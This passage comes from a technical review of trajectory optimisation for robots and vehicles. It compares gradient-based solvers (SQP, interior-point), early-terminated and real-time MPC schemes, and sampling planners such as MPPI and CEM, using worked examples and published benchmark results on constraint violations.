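| SNOPT | SQP | 83.3% | about 88% |
| OpenSQP | SQP | 83.3% | about 88% |
| IPOPT | interior-point | 82.6% | 89% |
| SLSQP | SQP | 80.5% | 87% |
| trust-constr | interior-point | 65.7% | 71% |

SNOPT's small lead over IPOPT therefore comes entirely from the overdetermined problems. IPOPT also had to approximate second derivatives, although it can use exact ones when they are available.

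Results on trajectory problems vary more. In *LIEIPM*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planned quadrotor flights from random initial poses to a target, with limits on the motor forces and no obstacles. IPOPT converged in 862 cases and SNOPT in 920, apparently out of 1,000. Teng and colleagues then added noise to the solutions and used them as new starting guesses. At the highest noise level, IPOPT converged in 654 cases and SNOPT in 919. Many of the failed runs in the benchmark reached the iteration limit.

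CROCODDYL, another solver in the same test, went from 993 successes to 5 at the highest noise level. When Teng and colleagues simulated the motion with the simpler Euler method, the solver converged in all 1,000 cases at that noise level. But the Euler method is less accurate because it lets the four numbers that encode orientation drift until they no longer describe a valid rotation. This makes it a poor choice if the aim is to avoid violations in the real world.

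Problems with contact are harder still. When a foot meets the ground, either the gap or the contact force must be zero, and this condition violates assumptions behind standard solvers. In *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control*, Nurkanović, Pozharskiy and Diehl (2023) built 603 problems from systems with contacts, friction and switches. Their best method, which used IPOPT, solved 73.8% of them with a limit of one hour per problem. Similar methods solved over 90% of the problems in an older collection.

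For control problems, Nurkanović and colleagues also count a solution as a failure if its objective value is at least twice the best known. More than 5% of IPOPT's results failed for this reason. Those plans met the constraints, so the 26.2% failure rate includes safe plans as well as solves that produced no usable plan.

These figures do not measure how often robots actually violate constraints. A fallback can keep a robot safe after a failed solve, and a robot can still crash after a successful one, as in Shi's parking tests. The test problems are also a poor sample of those robots face, since most CUTEst problems are unrelated to robotics and the quadrotor had no obstacles to avoid.

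### Starting from more than one place

One remedy is to try several starts. In the corridor, a start drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 leads to the wrong gap 48% of the time. The chance that five independent starts all lead there is 2.6%.

Planners that replan continually often start from the previous plan instead. This saves time because SQP methods, as Joshy and Hwang note, benefit from a good initial guess. But it also tends to keep the solver on the same side of the pillar, so the same failure can recur at every replan.

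Izzo, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs*, ran IPOPT and SNOPT on 28 spacecraft trajectory problems, with 128 random starts for each configuration and more than 300,000 runs in total. They measured the computation needed per success by dividing the computation spent on all runs by the number of runs that ended at a feasible point. If one start in ten succeeds and all runs take equally long, each success takes as much computation as ten runs. That may be too slow for a robot that replans ten times a second, though a mission designer can wait.

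Izzo and colleagues also found that building a trajectory forwards from its beginning and backwards from its end, and making the two halves meet, consistently worked better than building it from one end only. They attribute this partly to more useful random starts, because the guesses then use information about both endpoints.

The planner can also draw several candidates, evaluate the constraint for each and run a single solve from the one with the smallest violation. With five draws in the corridor, the solver still ends in the wrong gap roughly a quarter of the time, because a candidate near x = 0.96 has a smaller violation than one at x = −0.5, although only the latter leads to a safe plan. With twenty draws the failure rate is at most 3%, because at least one draw is very likely to be feasible. Evaluating twenty candidates usually takes much less computation than running five full solves,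 but the method depends on feasible plans being common enough to draw.

Topology-based planning chooses which side of each obstacle to pass before solving, so finding the safe side doesn't depend on a lucky starting point. In the corridor, the planner solves once with x ≤ 0 and once with x ≥ 0. The right-hand solve reports local infeasibility, but the left-hand solve finds the safe gap. Five obstacles give 32 combinations of sides. If only one is safe and random starts land in each equally often, a planner needs 146 starts for a 99% chance of trying the safe one, compared with 32 solves to try each combination once. Trying them all is practical only with few obstacles. A solve can also fail within its own combination, for example because the robot cannot turn tightly enough, and even Lee's planner, which tried every combination, did not prevent all violations.

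For problems with contact, Nurkanović and colleagues first solve a relaxed problem in which the product of gap and force can be as large as 1. They then reduce this limit tenfold and solve again, starting from the previous solution. On a subset of 167 problems, starting with too small a limit cut the number solved by almost 30% with one version of the method, mainly because the solver converged to much worse local minima. Loosening the constraints at first therefore helps the solver find better solutions, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the final one.

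Bouchet and colleagues divide the work between two solvers. In their example, a driver wants a cheap car park and cares little about the exact space. The price jumps from one car park to the next, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based solver no guidance. A derivative-free search therefore chooses where the trajectory ends, and IPOPT computes the trajectory to that point. A planner could choose which side of a pillar to pass in the same way. But the derivative-free method they use is usually efficient only up to a few dozen variables, so the designer has to know which few decisions to give it.

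A global search over the whole plan would not require such knowledge. This is easy in the corridor, because seven points spaced 0.6 apart, from −1.8 to 1.8, include one in the safe gap. But a plan with ten steps and two numbers per action has twenty variables, and a grid with seven values for each has about 80 million billion points. Exact methods with integer variables avoid checking every point, but they are also limited to small problems.

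## Solvers stopped before they converge

A solver that would converge to a safe plan can still return an unsafe one if its deadline comes before it converges. Waiting for a better plan is also dangerous, because the robot keeps moving while the solver runs.

Diehl, Bock and Schlöder (2005), in *A Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Nonlinear Optimization in Optimal Feedback Control*, simulated an extreme case, a kite that has to fly figures of eight on 50-metre lines. Small errors grow more than fivefold in each eight-second loop, so the kite needs constant correction. Without feedback, it hit the ground seven seconds after starting from one disturbed position. An exact solve took about eight seconds on their workstation, so the optimal plan would have arrived after the crash.

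### One linearised solve per control period

Diehl and colleagues propose the real-time iteration, which performs a single SQP-type step in each control period and applies the result. The solver never finishes any one problem. It carries its progress over to the next problem, which is usually almost the same. Each period has three stages:

1. Preparation. Before the new measurement arrives, the solver linearises the problem around the current plan and does most of the linear algebra.
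2. Feedback. When the measurement arrives, the solver completes the calculation and the robot applies the first action at once.
3. Transition. The solver removes that action from the plan and starts the next period from the rest.

The kite's flight has a fixed end, so its plan gets shorter each time the solver replans. In ordinary MPC the horizon moves with the robot, so the solver shifts the old plan forward by one step and adds a new action at the end.

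The work can be split this way because the measurement enters the equations in only one place, the condition that the plan starts from the current state. For the kite, preparation took up to 0.8 seconds of each one-second period, but the first response came within 0.05 seconds of the measurement. The kite never hit the ground from any of the starting positions tested, and by the third loop it was close to its intended path. But the kite's equations of motion were the only constraints in this problem, so the test provides no evidence about how well the scheme stays within limits.

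### A tyre force after one, two and three solves

A small example shows how stopping a solver early affects a limit. Let p be the force between a tyre and the road, with lengthwise and sideways components, in units of the largest force the tyre can deliver. The force must stay within the unit circle, so |p|² ≤ 1. The controller's target is (1, 0.5), which is full braking with some cornering, and it minimises the squared distance to that target. The problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a worse local optimum. The best allowed force is (0.894, 0.447).

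Suppose the previous plan used pure braking, (1, 0). The solver replaces the circle with its tangent at that point, so the lengthwise force only has to be at most 1. The target satisfies this, so the first solve returns the target. Each later solve linearises at the previous result.

| Solve | Linearised at | Result | Excess in squared force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.45) | 0.0125 |
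| 3 | (0.9, 0.45) | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.00004 |

Stopping after one solve leaves the squared force 25% over the limit, and the force about 12% over. A real tyre cannot deliver that force, so it starts to slide, and the car brakes or turns less than the plan assumed.

The excess depends only on how far the solver moves. If it linearises at q and takes a step d, then

```
|q + d|² − 1 = (|q|² − 1 + 2 q·d) + |d|²
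```

The linearised constraint requires the part in brackets to be zero or less. When the solver takes a step that makes it exactly zero, the excess is |d|². The first step in the table has length 0.5, so it leaves an excess of 0.25.

The real-time iteration therefore works well when little changes between periods. If the target direction turns steadily by 0.1 radians (about 6°) per period, one solve per period leaves an excess of about 1%. Doubling the control rate halves the turn per period and cuts the excess to about 0.25%. The 25% excess in the table comes from a 27° turn within a single period.

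When a robot has to stay outside a circle, the linearised constraint is stricter than the true one. The constraint is now |p|² ≥ 1, and the term |d|² adds clearance. Suppose the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 metre centred at (0, 0), and the target is (0, 1.5), which is allowed. If the solver linearises at (1, 0), the tangent keeps the robot at x ≥ 1, so the first solve returns (1, 1.5), a metre from the target. The second solve reaches the target. Stopping after the first solve therefore gives a worse plan, but a safe one. In practice this protection is only partial, because the robot's position depends on its actions through a nonlinear model, and linearising that model can place the robot too near the obstacle or too far from it.

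### When the error shrinks from period to period

Diehl and colleagues prove that the solver's steps shrink from one period to the next according to

```
next step ≤ (κ + ω/2 · this step) · this step
```

Here κ measures the error in the solver's approximate second derivatives, and ω measures how quickly the derivatives change as the plan changes. The main condition is that the bracket is less than 1 at the first step. With κ = 0.1 and ω = 1, a first step of size 0.5 leads to a second of at most 0.175 and a third of at most 0.033. A first step of size 2 makes the bracket 1.1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

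The theorem also assumes that the system follows the model exactly after one initial disturbance. It leaves out inequality constraints, such as obstacles and actuator limits, because convergence is hard to prove when the set of active constraints changes. Diehl and colleagues include such constraints in their software and report no difficulty with them.

A later analysis by Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky, in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, covers inequality constraints and continuing disturbances. It bounds the distance e between the solver's current estimate and the exact solution:

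```
next e ≤ a · (e + b · change in state),    valid while e + b · change in state ≤ ε
```

The factor a is below 1 and falls as the solver runs more iterations per period. The constant b limits how fast the exact solution moves as the state changes, and ε is the radius within which the solver converges. Take a = 0.5, b = 1 and ε = 1. If the state changes by 0.2 each period, the error settles at 0.2 or less. A second iteration per period reduces a to 0.25 and the error to about 0.07. But if the state changes by 0.9 when the error is 0.2, their sum of 1.1 exceeds ε and the bound no longer applies.

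Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove that the constraints hold if the first plan is accurate enough, the disturbances are small enough and the solver performs enough iterations per period. They expect the theoretical number of iterations to be too conservative for certifying a real controller. In their simulated lane change at 108 km/h in gusty wind, two iterations per period were enough to satisfy the car's 7° yaw limit exactly. The simulation could wait for the solver, but this implementation was too slow for a real car, because even a single iteration took 67 milliseconds on average in MATLAB on a laptop and the sampling period was 40 milliseconds.

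A sudden obstacle can break these conditions even if the robot's state has barely changed. When a pedestrian steps out, the constraints change, and the exact solution can move far from the old plan, perhaps to the other side of the pedestrian. A solver that starts from the old plan may then head towards a point of local infeasibility instead of the new solution.

*Advanced-Step Real-Time Iterations with Four Levels* (Frey, Nurkanović and Diehl, 2024) describes a controller that uses the preparation time to predict the next state and improve its plan for that state before the measurement arrives. If the derivatives are exact and the solver has converged for the predicted state, the paper's bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the prediction error and is zero when the prediction is perfect. The method helps little against an unpredicted gust or pedestrian, because the controller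 then has only one solve to respond.

### Stopping without losing feasibility

Another approach is to keep the old plan unless the solver finds a new one that satisfies every constraint. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) give the theory in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)*. The controller relies on recursive feasibility, so it already has a feasible plan, the shifted old one, before the solver starts. The solver then looks for improvements until time runs out, and the robot adopts a new plan only if it is feasible and reduces the objective function sufficiently. The robot still converges to its goal, although the controller never computes an optimal plan.

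The guarantee requires an accurate model, a feasible first plan, and a region at the end of the horizon where a simple controller is safe. It also reduces performance, because the robot may go the long way round an obstacle if the first plan does.

Ordinary SQP suits this approach poorly because its intermediate plans can violate constraints, as the first solve in the tyre example did. *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that repairs each plan before returning it. The solver computes the derivatives once, then repeatedly re-evaluates the constraints and corrects the plan with the same derivatives.

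In the tyre example, each correction uses the slope of the constraint at (1, 0). The results are (1, 0.5), (0.875, 0.5) and (0.867, 0.5), with excesses of 0.25, 0.016 and 0.002. They converge to (0.866, 0.5), which lies on the circle, so the plan is feasible. It is slightly suboptimal because that force is 0.134 from the target, while the best allowed force is 0.118 from it. The corrections take little computation because they need no new derivatives. The plan is feasible only once the corrections have converged, so the solver can stop safely between rounds of corrections but not during one.

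Numerow and colleagues tested the method on 1:28-scale cars, on a track 46 centimetres wide with physical walls. The controller ran every 33 milliseconds, and each run took 8 milliseconds on average. They also solved the recorded problems with a single step of standard SQP and with IPOPT.

| Measure | Real car (3 experiments) | Simulation (4 noise levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which feasible SQP converged | 97.5–98.2% | 96.0–98.1% |
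| Its runtime relative to one standard SQP step | 1.54–1.58 times | 1.27–1.54 times |
| IPOPT's runtime relative to feasible SQP | 3.57–3.76 times | 3.32–3.88 times |

On the real car's problems, IPOPT would therefore have needed roughly 29 milliseconds on average, almost the whole period. Whenever feasible SQP did not converge, the car followed its previous plan, shifted in time. At the highest noise level in simulation, feasible SQP failed to converge at about 64 of 1,600 control steps, or six times a lap. Numerow and colleagues report that the fallback worked well, and the real car drove many consecutive laps of 5.5 seconds.

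The track edge was a soft constraint, so a plan could count as feasible and still cross it. These results therefore do not measure how often the car hit a wall. The theorem guarantees that a feasible plan still exists after several solver failures in a row, provided that disturbances are small enough and that a car slightly off its precomputed lap can return to it within a few steps. Covering more failures requires smaller disturbances. If errors can grow by 20% per step, the disturbance limit for five failures in a row is about a seventh of the limit for one. Because every plan has to end at a fixed point of the precomputed lap, the controller cannot drive a faster lap.

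*Robust to Early Termination Model Predictive Control*, by Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, allows the solver to stop at any moment. The method starts from the shifted old plan, tightens the constraints slightly and uses a barrier to keep the search inside them. When time runs out, the controller adopts the new plan only if it has a lower cost than the old one.

They tested it on a simulated F-16 with limits on its pitch rate and angle of attack, cutting off the computation at a random moment in each 100-millisecond period. Their method never violated a constraint in 2,000 runs, so its true violation rate in this scenario is probably below 0.15%. An earlier method, which guarantees stability after an early stop but not constraint satisfaction, violated constraints in about 13% of runs.

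Stopping early reduced performance only slightly. The early-stopping method ran every 100 milliseconds, and its tracking measure was 8% worse than that of ordinary MPC with unlimited computing power. An ordinary solve could take 380 milliseconds, and running ordinary MPC only every 400 milliseconds made the measure 52% worse.

The assumptions are much more restrictive than the test results suggest. The system must be linear and the constraints convex, which excludes problems where the planner must choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The proof also assumes that the solver moves continuously, but a computer runs it in discrete steps. If a step violates a constraint, the program stops and uses the previous point. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues leave a proof for this discrete version to future work.

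### Checking the plan after a single iteration

For nonlinear robots, a simpler compromise is to run one iteration of an ordinary solver and check the result. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, do this for a robot arm. After each iteration, their program checks the limits on joint positions and speeds and the distances to obstacles. The arm uses the new plan if it passes and otherwise continues with the previous one. If only the motor torques are too high, the program reduces them to their limits and recalculates the motion.

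The planner also tries to keep at least one predicted state in a safe set, a region from which the arm should be able to stop without a collision. A neural network approximates this set. If the planner finds no acceptable new plan in time, the arm follows the old one to the safe state and then a separate trajectory that brings it to rest. The planner does not check after each iteration whether the plan reaches the safe set, because Lunardi and colleagues found that this check caused many unnecessary stops. As a result, the planned state was sometimes slightly outside the set.

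Lunardi and colleagues ran each planner on 400 simulated reaching tasks. With a margin of more than 30% on the safe set, their best version failed in fewer than 2% of the tasks. Only their new planners had the checks and the stopping procedure, so comparisons with the standard planners do not isolate the effect of either. One standard planner never failed, although it also ran a single unchecked iteration per step. It required every plan to end with the arm at rest. Conservative planning can evidently leave enough room to absorb the errors of stopping a solver early, but this planner's cost was more than 30% above the best known, compared with 15–18% for the new planners.

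The checks also take time. On a real arm with a 10-millisecond control period, 99% of solves finished within 8.29 milliseconds, but the full cycle, which included the checks and other Python code, met the deadline only 92% of the time. The arm violated no constraints, even when a person deliberately guided it towards obstacles. But because of high joint friction, the planner used its own predicted states instead of measured ones, so the experiment did not test how well it corrects for disturbances.

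Reusing the old plan is safe only while its assumptions hold. Suppose a robot is moving at 5 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and replans every 0.1 seconds. It needs 2.5 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 4 metres ahead on its path, the robot can follow its old plan for 1.5 metres, or three periods, before it has to brake. If the obstacle appears 2 metres ahead, both the old plan and braking in a straight line are unsafe. The robot then needs a new plan that swerves, but this is when the solver is furthest from a solution and most needs extra iterations.

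In such an emergency, the best option may be to solve the problem fully, if the solver is fast enough. Sharma, Goh and Djeumou (2026), in *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds*, tested how quickly a solver can plan racing and collision avoidance without an earlier plan to start from. They aimed for five to ten plans a second and concluded that IPOPT was unsuitable for real-time use. The commercial interior-point solver KNITRO performed much better, and they attribute this to how it updates the barrier and handles ill-conditioned problems.

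Sharma and colleagues built their starting guess from a steady driving state that satisfies the car's equations of motion, which reduced the initial constraint violation by three to four orders of magnitude compared with a poor guess. In one simulated emergency at 90 km/h, the car could avoid the obstacles only by drifting, and the solver found such a plan in 72 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.8 metres. The fastest solves took 55 milliseconds for a plan 260 metres long. Neither figure is an upper bound on solve time, so a car using this method would still need a fallback for a solve that runs late.

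## How sampling planners miss or average away safe plans

Sampling planners avoid some of the problems of gradient-based solvers. They never linearise constraints, so they cannot produce linearised constraints that contradict each other, and a fixed number of samples takes roughly the same time at every replan. But a sampling planner can only work with the plans it draws, so it may miss every safe plan, or draw many safe plans and average them into an unsafe one.

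### MPPI, CEM and constrained CEM

MPPI starts from a nominal plan, usually the previous plan shifted forward by one step. At each replan it does the following:

1. Draw M action sequences u^(1), …, u^(M) by adding random noise to the nominal plan.
2. Run each sequence through the model and add up its cost J, including any penalties.
3. Give each sequence a weight that falls exponentially with its cost.
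4. Average the sequences with those weights and carry out the first action.

In symbols, with temperature λ,

```
w_m  = exp(−J_m/λ) / [exp(−J_1/λ) + … + exp(−J_M/λ)]
plan = w_1 · u^(1) + … + w_M · u^(M)
```

If two samples have costs of 10 and 12, their weights are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 55% and 45% at a temperature of 10.

Sampling planners usually account for obstacles in the cost function. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adds a large fixed penalty for each predicted state in which the drone collides, and the drone avoided every obstacle in its simulated tests. A plan that crosses an obstacle quickly therefore gets a smaller total penalty than one that crosses it slowly. If all the samples spend the same number of steps inside the obstacle, the penalty cancels out of the weights, and MPPI weights the plans only by how well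 they perform the task. A planner can instead reject colliding samples by giving them a weight of zero.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) changes the sampling distribution itself. It draws M action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the K with the lowest cost, called the elites, and fits a new distribution to them:

```
new mean     = average of the elites
new variance = average squared distance of the elites from the new mean
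```

It repeats this for several rounds, then executes the final mean or the best sample. It weights the elites equally. The spread usually shrinks each round, whereas standard MPPI keeps its noise fixed.

Ordinary CEM can choose an unsafe elite if its cost is low enough. In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) change the ranking to prevent this. Their method sorts the samples by how badly they violate the constraint. If fewer than K are safe, the elites are the K samples with the smallest violations. Otherwise, the elites are the K safe samples with the best objective values. For example, with 1,000 samples, 50 elites and 20 safe samples, the elites are the 20 safe samples and the 30 unsafe samples with the smallest violations. Earlier planners discarded every violating trajectory, which gives no guidance when all of them violate the constraint.

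Wen and Topcu sample policies instead of action sequences. Each sample is a set of weights for a small neural network that steers a simulated robot, and the constraint applies to an average over trajectories. In one of their four tests, a policy counted as feasible if it reached the goal without entering a forbidden region in at least half of its trajectories, so feasibility is a much weaker requirement there than for a single plan.

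Wen and Topcu's method found feasible policies in all four tests, starting from random infeasible ones. A gradient-based method designed for constraints needed many more samples or settled on an infeasible policy. But when Wen and Topcu started one test from a feasible policy, their method left the feasible region early on and returned later, so stopping it early could have produced an infeasible policy. Their convergence theorem also allows the method to settle on a local optimum.

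### When every sample is unsafe

If a fraction p of the sampling distribution is safe, the chance that M independent samples are all unsafe is (1 − p)^M. Suppose a planner looks 30 steps ahead, and a random action keeps the robot safe at each step with probability 0.7, independently of the other steps. Then p is 0.7^30, or about 2.3 in 100,000. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

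| Chance of staying safe at each step | Steps | Safe fraction p | 1,000 samples all unsafe | 65,536 samples all unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.0023% | 98% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.12% | 29% | about 0 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 0.47% | 0.9% | about 0 |

In the first case, the planner needs about 204,000 samples for a 99% chance of drawing at least one safe plan. Halving the horizon works much better than multiplying the samples by 65, but a planner with a short horizon may not account for an obstacle until it is too late to turn.

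Steps are not independent in practice. A robot that has turned away from a wall tends to stay away from it, so p can be much higher than this calculation gives. But p can also be lower, for instance when the only safe plan is a long swerve that requires thirty consistent steering commands, which independent noise at each step rarely produces.

A safe plan may exist even if the planner draws no safe sample. If all 65,536 samples are unsafe, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the probability that a sample is safe, is about 4.6 in 100,000. In the example the true value is half that, but an empty safe set would also produce only unsafe samples. Even in a convex problem, where a gradient-based solver can prove that no safe plan exists by finding local infeasibility, a sampling planner cannot, because it evaluates the costs only at the points it draws.

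The failure can also go unnoticed. When every sample breaks a constraint, a planner that rejects unsafe samples has none left and must use a fallback. A planner that only penalizes violations still calculates weights and returns a plan, and nothing in that calculation indicates that all the samples were unsafe.

### When only a few samples are safe

A single safe sample may not be enough for MPPI to produce a safe plan. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is safe and the samples' costs differ only by a fixed penalty on each unsafe one. If the penalty is five times the temperature, the safe sample gets only 13% of the total weight, and the other 999 share the rest. The safe sample gets 52% if the penalty is seven times the temperature and 99.4% if it is twelve times.

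The plan is then almost a copy of that one sample, including its random noise. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 1,000 if all 1,000 samples have equal weight, and close to 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, note that hard rejection of infeasible trajectories reduces the effective sample size.

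With the 15-step horizon in the table, about five samples in 1,000 are safe. Averaging five equally weighted samples reduces the random noise in the plan by a factor of about 2, compared with 32 for all 1,000. Rejecting the unsafe samples removes their influence but leaves a jerkier plan, and the next replan starts from that plan.

### Refitting, warm starts and shrinking variance

These calculations assume that the planner keeps sampling from the same distribution. Refitting that distribution can make safe plans much more likely. In the 30-step example, suppose the cost counts the unsafe steps and CEM keeps the best 50 of 1,000 samples. These 50 elites are safe at 86% of their steps on average. If refitting raises the chance of staying safe at each step to 86%, about 1.1% of plans will be safe, so the next 1,000 samples should include about 11 safe plans.

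This works because the cost penalizes a plan with ten unsafe steps more than one with five. If the cost records only whether a plan collides, all unsafe plans get the same penalty. The elites are then the plans that perform best on the task, which may be those that drive straight through the obstacle.

Starting from the previous plan has a similar benefit. If the old plan is far enough from obstacles that noise leaves each step safe with probability 0.99, about 74% of 30-step samples are safe. As with gradient-based solvers, a sudden obstacle on the planned path removes this advantage.

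Refitting can also make the planner converge on an unsafe plan. In the corridor with a pillar, the safe gap is on the left, around x = −1, and the gap on the right, around x = 0.96, is too narrow. Suppose constrained CEM keeps 10% of its samples and starts with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The safe gap is more than seven standard deviations away, so the planner will almost never draw a safe sample. The elites cluster around 0.96, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 after the first refit, below 0.01 after the second and below 0.001 after the third. More rounds or samples will not help, because every new sample lands in the same unsafe gap.

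The planner succeeds when it starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 4% of the first samples are safe. Roughly half of the elites are in or near the safe gap, and the rest are in the narrow gap on the right. The refitted mean is about 0.05, in the middle of the pillar, but the standard deviation is still 0.92. In the next round, about 15% of the samples are safe, so all the elites are safe and the distribution moves into the safe gap. A planner that stopped after one refit and carried out the mean would hit the pillar.

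A designer can keep a planner sampling other routes by setting a minimum standard deviation, or by adding samples that do not depend on the current distribution. *MP-MPPI* (2026) adds such samples using 27 motion primitives, which are preset manoeuvres. In 100 simulated runs through a dense field of obstacles, the primitives increased the average distance travelled from 48.0 to 66.6 metres because the planner escaped local minima more often. Ordinary MPPI collided in only one of its runs, so its main problem in this test was getting stuck.

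### Averaging two safe routes

Drawing more samples does not solve the averaging problem. Patrick and Bakolas (2024) point out in *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* that MPPI assumes the weighted average of its samples will be safe, and they give several examples in which it is not.

One such case is the point robot, which can pass its round obstacle of radius 1 metre at a sideways offset of −1.5 or +1.5 metres from the centre. Suppose half of the samples take each route and MPPI rejects all the others. If one side receives a share w of the total weight, the average offset towards that side is

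```
1.5 · w − 1.5 · (1 − w) = 1.5 · (2w − 1)
```

The halfway point is clear of the obstacle if this is at least 1, which requires w to be at least 5/6. One side must therefore have five times the weight of the other. MPPI's weights have the ratio exp(ΔJ/λ), where ΔJ is the difference in cost, so the average is safe only if

```
ΔJ ≥ λ · ln 5 ≈ 1.61 · λ
```

If one side's cost is lower by 1, the temperature must be at most 0.62. If the whole path has to be clear, not just the halfway point, the offset must be at least 1.155 metres and the cost advantage at least 2.04 times the temperature.

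With equal costs, the average is unsafe at every temperature unless most of the samples happen to fall on one side of the obstacle. If only five safe samples remain after rejection, they all fall on the same side about 6% of the time. More samples make this failure more likely, because with thousands of them the two sides balance almost exactly and the average goes through the centre of the obstacle.

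Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, show why repeated updates do not necessarily fix this problem. They prove that each update of the ideal algorithm, with unlimited samples, increases the average of exp(−J/λ) over the sampling distribution until it reaches a stationary point. This average depends on the costs of the sampled plans, not on the cost of their mean, so it can be high for a distribution centred on a plan that hits an obstacle if the distribution is wide enough to reach safe plans on both sides.

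Their alternative is a mixture, a weighted sum of several normal distributions, each with its own mean plan. The planner calculates how likely each sample is to have come from each component, and updates each component's mean mostly from the samples likely to have come from it. One component can then represent the left route and another the right. The planner must carry out one component's plan, because the mean of the whole mixture would again lie between the routes.

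Wang and colleagues simulated a car driving at constant speed among several obstacles and compared a single normal distribution with a mixture of two. For each update, the planner kept sampling until it had at least 1,024 feasible trajectories.

| Sampling distribution | Updates per action | Samples drawn | Samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single normal | 1 | 268,288 | 56.11% |
| Mixture of two | 1 | 239,616 | 50.85% |
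| Single normal | 5 | 1,083,392 | 45.65% |
| Mixture of two | 5 | 1,092,608 | 46.11% |

With one update per action, the single distribution needed 12% more samples. With five updates, the difference disappeared, and the mixture had slightly more rejections. These figures are counts of unsafe samples, not collisions, so they do not show which planner drove more safely. Wang and colleagues report only one total for each planner, with no measure of variation.

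A simple calculation suggests why five updates helped the single distribution. Suppose both sides of the round obstacle are equally cheap and only offsets close to −1.5 or +1.5 receive any weight. If the planner samples around an offset μ with standard deviation σ, more samples land on the nearer side, and the new average is

```
1.5 · tanh(1.5 · μ/σ²)
```

With σ = 1 and a start 10 cm off centre, five updates give offsets of 0.22, 0.48, 0.93, 1.33 and 1.45 metres. The plan is still unsafe after the first update, but by the fourth it has moved far enough to one side to be safe. With σ = 2, the offset shrinks towards zero instead, as it does for any σ above 1.5. Wide noise makes it easier to find safe routes, but it can also keep the averaged plan between them.

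Committing to one side is also risky, because the planner may not switch when the other side becomes better. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, both planners initially favoured turning right around an obstacle. The obstacle then grew until the left-hand route was better. The mixture had kept some weight on the left and switched within two iterations, but the single distribution stayed on the right.

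### Clustering the samples

Patrick and Bakolas also keep the routes separate, but identify them after sampling. Their planner uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points within a set distance of each other. It groups samples with similar actions and costs, computes an MPPI average within each group, and chooses the average with the lowest cost. When an obstacle lies between two safe routes, this produces two safe candidates and an unsafe one, which the planner rejects because its cost is higher. The method needs no extra samples. Unlike Wang and colleagues' mixture, it also doesn't require the designer to specify the number of groups in advance.

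The grouping distance is hard to choose for long plans. In a plan with 30 steps and two numbers per action, independent noise of standard deviation σ puts two typical samples about 11σ apart, and this distance varies by only about σ. A grouping distance well below 11σ leaves almost every sample in its own group, while one well above it merges the two routes.

Even when samples are grouped correctly, their average can be unsafe. For example, the points (1.2, 0.8) and (2.8, 0.8) are on the same side of the obstacle centred at (2, 0), each 1.13 metres from its centre, but their average, (2, 0.8), is inside it. The planner can catch this by running the averaged plan through the model, which adds one rollout to the thousand it has already done. If the average breaks a constraint, the planner can instead carry out the safe sample with the lowest objective value.

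In *CSC-MPPI*, Park, Jang and Kim (2025) also move each sample towards the feasible region with gradient steps before grouping the samples with DBSCAN. Their planner then carries out the group representative with the best objective value. This helps with both failures, because the gradient steps may create a safe plan even if the planner draws none at first.

Park and colleagues say that the method guarantees that hard constraints are met, but gradient steps can stall in a nonconvex problem. Every sample that starts to the right of the pillar in the corridor could end in the narrow gap, leaving the planner with only unsafe groups to choose from. The guarantee therefore holds only if the gradient steps succeed for at least one sample and the planner carries out a plan it has checked.

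### Choosing the temperature

The ln 5 condition suggests using a very low temperature, so that the lower-cost route dominates, but this also concentrates the weight on fewer samples. Lei and colleagues prove one bound for each side of this trade-off. They compare the best possible plan, the ideal MPPI plan that unlimited samples would give, and the MPPI plan from M samples.

Their first bound limits the distance between the ideal MPPI plan and the best plan:

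```
distance ≤ R + (2 · √n · u_max / p_r) · exp(−g/λ)
```

Here n is the number of values in the plan, u_max is the largest action allowed, and p_r is the chance of drawing a sample within a distance r of the best plan. The smallest extra cost of any plan more than R away from the best one, minus an allowance for the extra cost of plans within r of it, is g. The bound holds for any R and any smaller r that make g positive. As λ falls, R and r can shrink too, and the bound goes to zero.

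The bound shows why planning is difficult when two routes are almost equally good. If g is 0.1 and p_r is 1 in 10,000, the exponential outweighs the small p_r only at temperatures below about 0.011. If the two routes are equally good, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes a single best plan. It also assumes that small changes to the plan cause only small changes in cost, which rules out a fixed penalty for touching an obstacle.

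Their second bound limits the distance between the ideal MPPI plan and the plan from M samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

```
distance ≤ 4 · u_max · √(n/(M·δ)) · exp(C²/(2λ²))
```

where every cost lies between 0 and C. Four times as many samples halve the bound, but the temperature has a much stronger effect. Lowering λ from C/2 to C/4 increases the exponential factor from about 7.4 to about 3,000. To keep the same bound, the planner would need about 163,000 times as many samples.

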